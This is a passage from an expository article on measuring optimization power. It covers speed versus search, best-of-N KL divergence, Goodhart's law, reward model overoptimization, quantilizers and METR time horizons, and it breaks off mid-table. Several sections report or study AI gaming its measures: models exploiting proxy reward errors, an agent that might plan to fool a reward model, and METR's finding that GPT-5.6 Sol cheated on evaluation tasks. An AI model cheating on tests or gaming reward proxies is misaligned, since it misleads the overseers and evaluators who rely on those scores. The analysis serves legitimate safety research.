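More speed stops helping once the searcher can test every candidate in the time it has. Suppose there are 2<sup>20</sup> candidates, about a million, and the searcher never tests the same one twice. If it has time to test half of them, it averages about 19.3 bits. Doubling its speed lets it test them all and get the full 20 bits.

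How much an extra bit of optimization helps, meaning a search through twice as many candidates, depends on the problem. If the quality of candidates follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2,000 about 3.4. If very good candidates are more common than a bell curve predicts, doubling the search can help much more. For example, if candidates become four times as rare each time their value doubles, drawing twice as many raises the typical value of the best one by about 41%.

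The speed prior, a rule for assigning probabilities to programs, trades running time against program length in a similar way. It halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length, and again each time its running time doubles. As *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* points out, doubling the running time therefore lowers the probability as much as adding one bit. This is reasonable because someone missing one bit of a program can try both possible values in twice the time.

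Scientific research may show the same diminishing returns. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew by about as much, so total output stayed roughly constant. Blind search would produce this pattern if effort doubled at a steady rate, because each doubling gains about one bit. But Goetz gave no data in the discussion, and he blamed poor organization, arguing that scientists can't keep up with most of what others discover. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had found this in his own field, where each of his experiments was much more complicated than the last.

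### What a better method buys

Doubling the speed of a blind search adds one bit of optimization, but a better method can gain far more from the same extra speed. A commenter on *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* gave the example of solving a system of linear equations. The time brute force takes grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, while the time for Gaussian elimination, which combines equations to remove one unknown at a time, grows only as a power of that number.

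Suppose each unknown is either 0 or 1 and there is exactly one solution. With 40 unknowns, brute force may have to test all 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, or about a trillion. Elimination takes a number of steps roughly equal to the cube of the number of unknowns, so it can solve for about 10,000 unknowns in a trillion steps. Finding the solution scores 40 bits for the brute-force search and about 10,000 bits for elimination.

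If we double the computer's speed, brute force can handle 41 unknowns in the same time, a gain of one bit, while elimination can handle about 2,600 more unknowns, a gain of about 2,600 bits. For brute force to match elimination's original 10,000 unknowns, we would have to speed it up by a factor with about 3,000 digits.

For some problems, nobody knows a comparable shortcut. The commenter doubted that such problems are a good model of intelligence. If they were, he argued, there would be no better way to build an intelligent agent than brute-force search. Raw speed would then matter much more.

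Yudkowsky took a similar view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He expected better cognitive algorithms to matter more than speed, and he didn't think sped-up humans would be superintelligences. The dominant species on the planet, he noted, isn't the one that evolved the fastest neurons. (This is weak evidence about computers, whose speeds differ far more than those of animals' neurons.)

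He also argued that better algorithms and more hardware make each other more valuable. His analogy was a million-dollar innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%, which is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million but a great one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, how much a faster computer helps depends on the program it runs, so speed has no fixed value in bits.

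### Power as a rate

The argument that speed adds no strength can also fail at its first premise, if strength is a rate. Dovetail Research defines optimization power as optimization per unit of time, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit of time. An optimizer that makes the same improvement in half the time then has twice the power. Altair's early formula also used a rate, the rate at which expected utility changes. Yudkowsky's optimization power is instead an amount, which corresponds to energy in the physics analogy.

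Bostrom uses "optimization power" differently, to mean the effort that goes into improving a system. He says the system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to this effort divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. *What is optimization power, formally?* found this definition too vague.

The two conventions can give opposite rankings. The quick puzzle-solver from the introduction solves a thousand 2-bit puzzles an hour, and the slow one solves a single 200-bit puzzle a year:

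| Optimizer | Bits per puzzle | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Quick solver | 2 | 0.56 |
| Slow solver | 200 | 0.0000063 |
| Slow solver, sped up 1,000 times | 200 | 0.0063 |
| Slow solver, sped up 87,600 times | 200 | 0.56 |

Speeding up the slow solver multiplies its rate but doesn't change its score per puzzle. If we measure strength by rate, the slow solver is weaker until it finishes a puzzle every six minutes, even though it can do what nobody else can.

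Richard Kennaway, in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's post, suggested measuring an agent in bits per second, but then objected that this would make the measure proportional to clock speed. You can't make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding it up a billionfold, he wrote. His objection works against a rate as a measure of *intelligence*, but a calculator's rate is still what we need if we want to know how much arithmetic an office can do in a day.

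A rate is also less stable for a single search than for a series of separate tasks. Suppose a blind searcher makes 1,000 draws a second. After one second it averages 10.8 bits. After an hour at the same speed it averages 22.6 bits, or only 0.0063 bits per second. Its power as a rate therefore depends on how long the search runs. The effect of doubling its speed also depends on what we hold fixed. The searcher reaches any given result in half the time, which doubles the rate, but its score after one second rises only from 10.8 bits to 11.8, or 9%.

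### Thinking time and playing strength

Researchers can measure how much extra computing time helps in board games by giving the same program more time and seeing how often it wins. Game programs have long relied on speed. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, examined over 100 million chess positions a second, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players place stones and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and then guides a search through possible future moves. He found that a program with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the games, as long as neither is close to perfect play.

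Jones noticed that a simple game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2,000 numbers and the other 1,000, each of the 3,000 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Both players are blind searchers, and one is about one bit stronger than the other. AlphaZero's method is much better than blind search, so the matching result doesn't show how AlphaZero works, but it does suggest that doubling the computing can have a similarly modest effect on it too.

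That result concerns computing used in training, which makes a player better, not just faster. Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much computing during play. Together, his two results imply that a player that searches twice as much as an otherwise identical opponent should win about 64% of games, slightly less than it would with twice the training. Near perfect play, neither kind of computing helps much, because there is little left to improve.

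*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyzes a part of Jones's data that isolates thinking time. Each search examined 64 positions during training, and only the number examined during play varied, so all the differences in strength came from searching more with the same network. A curve fitted to some of these results accurately predicted strength at other amounts of search.

Others have found similar patterns for training. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros trained AlphaZero programs to play Connect Four and Pentago. Each doubling of the computing used added about the same number of Elo points. (In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.) *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that in Hex, the number of points per doubling was also the same for every board size.

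How much extra thinking time helps depends on how good the player is, as it did for the equations. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, as much weaker when it played without searching. It also gained more strength from extra thinking time than conventional game programs did. A network that recognizes promising moves spends less of its extra time on bad ones.

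Language models have shown diminishing returns too. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it plotted the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest against the logarithm of the computing used to answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread such charts. Each equal step along a logarithmic axis multiplies the computing, so a steady rise in accuracy requires rapidly increasing amounts of computing.

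### Contests that speed decides

A small advantage in speed can matter far more when an opponent is reacting. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen describes a trade-off from control theory in which a controller's speed, its accuracy or power, and its intelligence can each make up for a lack of the others. A crude robot arm can do surprising things if its controls respond within milliseconds, and a financial trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades and turn a rival's profit into a loss.

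His clearest example is a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors with a high-speed camera. It watches the opponent's hand take shape and throws whatever beats it. Against an opponent who throws at random, a player can't win more than a third of the rounds on average through intelligence alone, but a fast enough robot can win all of them. Twenty wins in a row would score 31.7 bits relative to random play. A slower copy of the same robot can't reliably achieve this, however long it plays, so speed alone changes which outcomes the robot can reach.

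Here more speed helps only if it brings the response time below a threshold. Suppose the opponent's throw becomes recognizable 60 milliseconds before it is complete. A robot that needs 70 milliseconds to respond gets no benefit from its camera, one that needs 50 wins every round, and one that needs 5 does no better.

Gwern's other examples don't isolate speed as well. AlphaStar, an AI system for the strategy game StarCraft, could control individual units faster and more precisely than any human. Researchers found victories won this way unsatisfying and tried to limit its speed. Gwern points out that we couldn't impose such a limit outside games. He adds that a virus is very stupid but reproduces too fast for many of its adversaries. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from the desk calculator that speed is harmless without intelligence.

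Speed can also substitute for intelligence when there is no opponent. Gwern suggests running ten fast copies of a language model in parallel and using another to pick the best answer. He estimates, but has not measured, that this could match a model ten times the size, and he warns that redundant answers spoil the method. Ten independent draws average 4.2 bits, but ten copies of the same answer yield only 1.4 bits, the same as one draw. Substituting speed for intelligence also becomes harder at the extremes. In a robot hand, a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed, so at some point it is easier to improve the controller than to make the hand faster.

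## Optimization pressure and how it differs from capability

Running ten copies of a language model and keeping the best answer increases the optimization pressure, which is how hard the process selects for a goal on that occasion. The capability of each copy, meaning what it can do, stays the same. An agent can be very capable and apply very little optimization pressure, or the reverse.

Suppose a chess position has 32 legal moves. A grandmaster playing for fun makes the first decent move that comes to mind, which is the fourth best. Compared with a random legal move, it scores 3 bits. With an hour to think, she would have found the best move and scored 5 bits. A beginner studies every move for an hour and picks the eighth best, which scores 2 bits. The beginner worked much harder, but the grandmaster got the better result. Her skill lies in which moves usually occur to her, and she did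 hardly any selection among those.

Natural selection is the opposite case, because it has exerted pressure for billions of years but has no capability in the grandmaster's sense. It can't look ahead or solve a new problem on request. If only the better-adapted half of a population reproduces, natural selection exerts one bit of pressure per generation, while a dog breeder who breeds only from the best quarter of each litter exerts two.

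*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on Gwern's website, describes many systems as a slow process that trains a fast one. The slow process, such as selection by death or bankruptcy, needs a huge number of trials but responds to real outcomes. The fast one, such as a brain or a company's planning department, learns from far fewer trials but may pursue the wrong thing. Crude optimization pressure can therefore produce a capable agent.

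### Pressure on an agent and pressure by an agent

An object can be under optimization pressure without exerting any. Engineers have put a lot of work into making bottle caps hold water in, but a bottle cap doesn't search for anything or correct its mistakes. An AI model can both undergo pressure and exert it. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, applies pressure to a model by repeatedly adjusting it so that behavior that earned high rewards becomes more common. Once trained, the model may exert pressure on its surroundings, possibly toward a different goal.

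Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, observes that people have predicted very different motivations for powerful AIs. An AI might want reward for its own sake, have a collection of habits that suit different contexts, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction rests on the same argument, that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways that training favors. So even if we knew exactly how much pressure training applied, we wouldn't know which motivation the model ended up with.

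Bostrom's "optimization power" is also pressure on a system. It is the design effort that goes into improving the system, and he divides it by recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of intelligence, to get the system's rate of improvement. If a team supplies 100 units of effort a year and recalcitrance is 50, the system gains 2 units of intelligence a year. If the system then starts to do as much design work as the team, it gains 4 a year.

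*What is optimization power, formally?* objects that this definition is empty. The objection is fair as long as nobody can measure effort and recalcitrance separately, because any observed growth rate then fits some value of recalcitrance. But the formula still shows what people disagree about when they argue over how fast AI could improve itself.

One argument set out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is that most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance then grows exponentially with intelligence, and constant effort produces only logarithmic growth. Against this, Yudkowsky points to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" himself.)

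### Effort and the number of tries

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post distinguishes power from effort. On this account, power is the effect a mind has on the world, as observed from outside, whatever kind of search it uses. Effort, also called pressure, depends on the searcher and is roughly the number of rounds of search times the resources used in each. For example, brute force and Gaussian elimination used equal effort on the linear equations, but brute force achieved 40 bits and Gaussian elimination about 10,000.

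The commenter who proposed the expected score per run instead used "optimization pressure exerted" to mean the number of bits an optimizer achieves on one occasion. So "pressure" can mean either the work put into a search or the resulting selection. In blind search, more work produces more selection, but a good method gets much more selection from the same work than blind search does.

A third commenter proposed a unit that connects the two. Imagine that the agent had generated *N* random options and kept the best, then ask which *N* would best explain its choice. If the chosen option is better than a fraction *u* of all options, and there are no ties, the likelihood of *N* is

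$$L(N)=N\,u^{N-1}$$

which is highest at *N* = −1/ln *u*. A choice that beats 99.9% of the options is therefore worth about 1,000 random tries. Taking the logarithm gives 10 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's measure.

The two scores differ for poor choices. An option that beats only 10% of the others scores 0.43 tries, which suggests the agent chose worse than a random draw would, but Yudkowsky's measure still gives it 0.15 bits. The new unit also shows how little we can learn from one choice. If an option beats 99.9% of the others, every *N* from about 230 to 2,700 is at least half as likely as the best estimate.

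If we estimate a single *N* from several choices, lapses lower the estimate a great deal. Suppose an agent makes three choices that beat 99.9%, 99% and 90% of the options. They average 6.6 bits, which would correspond to 100 tries, but the best single estimate is only 26, because an agent that took the best of 100 options every time would rarely make a choice as poor as the third. A grandmaster who alternates between careful and careless moves would therefore get a low estimate that would tell us little about how well she could play.

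### Selection and control

Counting tries suits some optimizers better than others. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two different kinds of process. A selection process, such as a program that tests thousands of bridge designs in simulation, can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on the one it outputs. A control process gets only one attempt. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer toward its target during a single flight.

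We know how many designs the bridge program tested, and we can compare its final design with a random one. The missile's alternatives are flights that never happened, so choosing its baseline takes much more judgment. The missile may also steer by a fixed formula and never compare two options. We could still say its flight was equivalent to a billion random tries, but this would describe how small the target was, not what the missile did.

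The most powerful controllers we can build have a search inside them. A chess program plays each game only once, but it examines many possible moves before making one. We can judge its choices by its own evaluation of positions or by its results in real games. Demski compares the difference between these two measures to the difference between a map and a territory. If the program overvalues its queen, searching harder will find cleverer ways to protect the queen, which may lose it the game.

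Selection can also need control. When testing an option takes a lot of resources, a searcher has to choose carefully what to test next, and it can't undo a wasted test. If it doesn't have the resources for even one test, it has to get the answer right the first time. If tests take almost no resources, it can check every option and needs no skill.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction exact and found problems with each. For example, natural selection is clearly selection but has no final result, which is a problem for the promising idea that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. He suggested that selection and control may be more like two ways to analyze a system than two kinds of system, and said he was probably still somewhat confused.

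### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Machine learning researchers usually measure pressure by how far selection moves a model's outputs from their original distribution. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, for example, use a limit on KL divergence as their measure of both "optimization pressure" and "optimization effort". For best-of-*N*, which draws *N* outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, the usual formula is

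$$D_{KL}=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}\ \text{nats}$$

The formula follows from ranking every possible output by score. Let *u* be the fraction that score lower than the winner. All *N* draws fall below a given *u* with probability *u<sup>N</sup>*, so best-of-*N* makes an output at that rank *Nu*<sup>*N*−1</sup> times as likely as a single draw does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor for the winner, and the formula follows because ln *u* averages −1/*N*.

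At *N* = 1,000 the divergence is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, but the optimization power of the best of 1,000 draws averages 10.8 bits (see the table of blind searches in "Whether speed alone makes a stronger optimizer"). The 2.3-bit difference has two causes.

Suppose a process picks at random from the best thousandth of all outputs. Its KL divergence is log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Its average optimization power is 11.41 bits, because Yudkowsky's measure adds the usual 1.44 bits for where the output happens to land within that thousandth. KL divergence doesn't count this chance effect, which accounts for 1.44 bits of the gap between the two measures.

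The other 0.83 bits arise because best-of-1,000 has no sharp cutoff. In 37% of runs, none of the 1,000 draws is in the best thousandth, so the winner comes from lower down. Best-of-1,000 therefore has 0.61 bits less average optimization power than the sharp cutoff, but 1.44 bits less divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the *N* draws. For example, if no output has a probability above one in a billion, the error at *N* = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

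In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-1,000 almost always returns the good one. The formula still gives 8.5 bits, but the true divergence is just under 1 bit and can never exceed it. That limit equals the 1 bit Yudkowsky's measure gives for hitting one of two equally likely targets.

Even an exact divergence can be a poor measure of pressure, because it doesn't depend on which answers are preferred. If a model starts every answer with a greeting that it previously used in one answer out of 1,024, its divergence rises by 10 bits even though the answers are no better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the same objection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, after finding that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*N* for the same improvement. They concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends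 for any one method but shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

### What pressure does to an imperfect proxy

Pressure matters most when a process selects for a proxy, a stand-in for what someone wants. Suppose each output has a true value, and its proxy score is that value plus an independent error. The value and the error each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the highest proxy score in 1,000 draws is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

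Its true value averages only half of that, about 2.3, because true value and error vary equally and contribute equally to the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Still, more pressure always helps here. If the errors varied more, true value would make up a smaller share of the score but would still rise with more pressure.

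This is no longer so if very large errors are common enough. Suppose instead that the proxy overrates every output by at least 1 point, and that the chance of an error above *z* points is 1/*z*<sup>2</sup>. (Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.) With many draws, the winner is almost always an output with an enormous error, and its true value is close to average:

| Draws | Proxy score, bell-curve errors | True value | Proxy score, heavy-tailed errors | True value |
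|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 56 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,770 | 0.003 |

The KL divergence of best-of-*N* is the same for both kinds of error, because it depends only on *N*. So we can't tell from the pressure alone whether selecting harder will help. We also need to know what the errors look like among outputs so extreme that the baseline almost never produces them.

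Other methods can do even worse for a given divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, one output in a million has an error above 1,000 points, and these errors average 2,000. A model that produced such outputs 1% of the time would raise its average proxy score by about 20 points, with no gain in true value. Its divergence from the baseline would be only 0.12 bits, so a penalty on KL divergence would hardly discourage this. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, which shows that such penalties don't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed.

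*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional form, selection favors errors in the proxy as well as true value, as in the bell-curve case. In the causal form, the agent changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In the extremal form, the proxy stops tracking the goal in unusual situations, and in the adversarial form, another agent exploits the proxy. The essay suggests that these failures tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization increases, so a proxy that passes every test at low pressure may still fail at high pressure.

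### Experiments with reward models

A reward model is an AI model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use its scores as a proxy for human judgment. To study how this proxy fails, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then used them to select answers.

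As pressure rose, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-*N* followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. So all the gains are gone when the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this formula using results up to *N* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *N* = 60,000.

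One of their findings bears directly on capability and pressure. They applied the same reward model to answers from two language models, one with 1.2 billion parameters and the other with 6 billion. They had expected the larger model to exploit errors in the proxy faster, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger model gave better answers to begin with and gained less from selection. In these experiments, then, the damage depended on the pressure and the proxy, and hardly at all on how capable the model was. (Neither model was planning how to fool the reward model, which a more capable agent might do.)

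*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar overoptimization in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model as an explicit proxy.

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the rise and fall is inevitable. According to their theorem, as *N* increases, the average true value either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It could rise and then fall, but it could also rise forever, fall forever, or fall and then rise, so even if the theorem is right, it doesn't prove that a decline is inevitable.

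The result is wrong as stated, because it does not hold for every bounded true value. Suppose we rank outputs by proxy score, and the bottom half are bad, the next 49% are good, and the top 1% are bad except for the top 0.001% of all outputs, which are good. A single draw is good 49% of the time, and the best of seven by proxy score is good 92% of the time. The best of 1,000 is good only 1% of the time, but the best of a million is almost always good, so quality rises, falls and rises again as the number of draws grows. The result does hold if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

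They also tested a practical remedy, using a sample of outputs with known true values to choose the best *N* (or a gentler selection rule). In one experiment, the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, but gentler selection still gave about 10% more true value than best-of-*N* once *N* reached about 50. Some proxies trained on noisy preferences were at odds with the true score from the start, and in those cases the best choice was no selection.

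Earlier theoretical work had found best-of-*N* worse than more complicated methods at raising the average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rate, meaning how often people prefer the selected answer to an ordinary one, is usually a more natural goal. For win rate, best-of-*N* is close to the best possible method if *N* is chosen well.

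Their proof also shows why *N* can be too large. Best-of-*N* never makes an output more than *N* times as likely as it was without selection. If the proxy and the true reward disagree about one pair of ordinary answers in 1,000, this can lower the win rate by at most 1 percentage point at *N* = 10. At *N* = 1,000, the limit reaches 100%, so the guarantee is worthless. But with a small *N*, best-of-*N* may never find the best answers.

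How much pressure a proxy can bear also depends on its training data. Aouad and colleagues model answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the proxy as something learned from *M* comparisons between answers. They prove that the gain in true value is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence in nats and *p* is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With enough data, *K* sets the limit. The best of 1,000 draws, at 5.9 nats, could gain at most 3.44 standard deviations, and it actually gains 3.24 with a perfect proxy. But once *K* exceeds the logarithm, extra pressure can't add anything. They recommend letting *K* grow with ln(*pM*), which for best-of-*N* means drawing more candidates in proportion to the relevant comparisons. Doubling *K* then means squaring the amount of data. If 1,000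 relevant comparisons can support about 7 nats, 14 nats will take about a million.

The tests used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, the judge was again an AI model, so we don't know whether human preferences would follow the same pattern.

### Quantilizers

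If too much pressure is dangerous, we could build a capable agent and limit how hard it selects. AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, called a "quantilizer", in 2016. It starts from a baseline distribution of actions considered fairly safe, such as what a human would do in its place. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition. Each action above the cutoff gets its baseline probability divided by *q*, and actions tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

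With *q* = 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as in the baseline, and the KL divergence is at most 6.6 bits. A more capable quantilizer predicts consequences better and so ranks actions better, but it can't exceed these limits. If a human would do something disastrous one time in a million, the quantilizer will do it at most one time in 10,000, however much its utility function favors disaster. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random apple is probably fine, but someone who searches the heap by a faulty standard might pick the rotten one every time.

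Sriraman and Block arrived at the same rule as a remedy for reward hacking, where a model earns a high proxy score without improving its true score. Their version draws *N* answers and returns a random one from the top 1/*M* of them. This never makes an answer much more than *M* times as likely as it was under the original model, so drawing more candidates no longer makes the results worse. With a well-chosen *M*, it does about as well as best-of-*N* at its best.

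Quantilization improves safety but reduces performance somewhat. In the bell-curve example, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% gets an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for best-of-1,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects a significant loss because limiting optimization restricts all of an agent's planning, good and bad, and doesn't expect the added safety to justify that loss. The paper also describes limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to optimize, which leaves its performance over shorter periods intact.

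More seriously, the limit applies to successes as much as to disasters. Suppose only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% finds such a plan at most once in ten million attempts, however intelligent it is. Lowering *q* to one in a billion could make the cure likely, but it would remove the guarantee against a one-in-a-million disaster. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns about its environment.

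The guarantee also depends on the baseline, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. Human behavior is an obvious candidate, but someone has to model it accurately, including how often people do rare and terrible things. The guarantee weakens further when an agent acts many times. If it chooses from the top 10% at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10<sup>20</sup> times as likely as in the baseline. Choosing once among whole 20-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but the agent must then either commit to a plan before seeing how the first step turns out or rank complete policies that specify how to respond to each outcome.

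## How strength is measured in present AI agents

The designer of a quantilizer has to supply a baseline distribution. People who test today's AI agents rarely have one, because nobody can list the possible results of a week's programming and say how likely each would be by chance. Many tests therefore compare agents with skilled people. These tests measure how long people would take to do the tasks an agent can complete, or how much it would cost to pay people for the same result.

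### Time horizons

The best-known of these measures is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

An agent's horizon measures the length of tasks by the time human experts need for them. It is not the agent's own running time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes or in a day. A faster computer doesn't change the agent's horizon unless a time limit was stopping it before, so the measure avoids the objection that speed alone shouldn't make an agent stronger. It would rank the slow puzzle-solver from the introduction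 above the quick one, provided human experts also need longer for the yearly puzzle.

To estimate a horizon, METR first times people with relevant expertise on each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next steps. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a logistic regression then predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the fitted curve is

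$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the same curve reaches 80%.

The two horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR has since re-estimated many models on a larger set of tasks, so these numbers illustrate the method, not current ability. The first figures imply a β of about 0.8. If we extend the curve, GPT-5 would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of less than 4 minutes, but would still complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

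Rankings can also depend on the success rate we choose. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a graph drawn at that level doesn't show how reliable the agents are. This matters less when someone can recognize a good result, because four independent attempts at a 50% task produce at least one success 94% of the time. If no one can, even an 80% success rate may be too low to be useful.

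### What human time leaves out

The time a person needs to complete a task reflects both its difficulty and its length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, and suggested that agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps.

If a task's difficulty depended only on its length, each minute of human work would carry the same risk of failure, and doubling the length would square the chance of success. A model with GPT-5's 50% horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on 44-minute tasks. GPT-5's actual 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so some short tasks must have been harder for it than their length suggests.

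The time people take on a task measures how hard it is for people, which can differ from how hard it is for a machine. A person might need days to multiply a thousand pairs of ten-digit numbers by hand, but a pocket calculator makes no mistakes. On a set of arithmetic tasks, the calculator's time horizon would be longer than any task in the set. A time horizon therefore applies only to the kind of task it was measured on, and METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other areas, including self-driving, but warned that much of that data was less robust.

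Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that there is no interval scale for AI capability, meaning a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement. A time horizon can show that one model ranks above another, but going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller gain in ability than going from eight to sixteen.

There are also too few hard tasks for measuring strong models. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in use in mid-2026 were meant to take 16 hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

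In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

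The update also included tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests at other organizations support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own research work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

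The way the tests score success may explain the gap. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. A program could score every task, which excluded most open-ended work. No task involved other agents, few required using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalized mistakes. A model can therefore be strong by an ordering of outcomes that a program can check and much weaker by the ordering an employer would use.

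### Whose ordering counts when an agent cheats

Even when a program can check the result, people may disagree about what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
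|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
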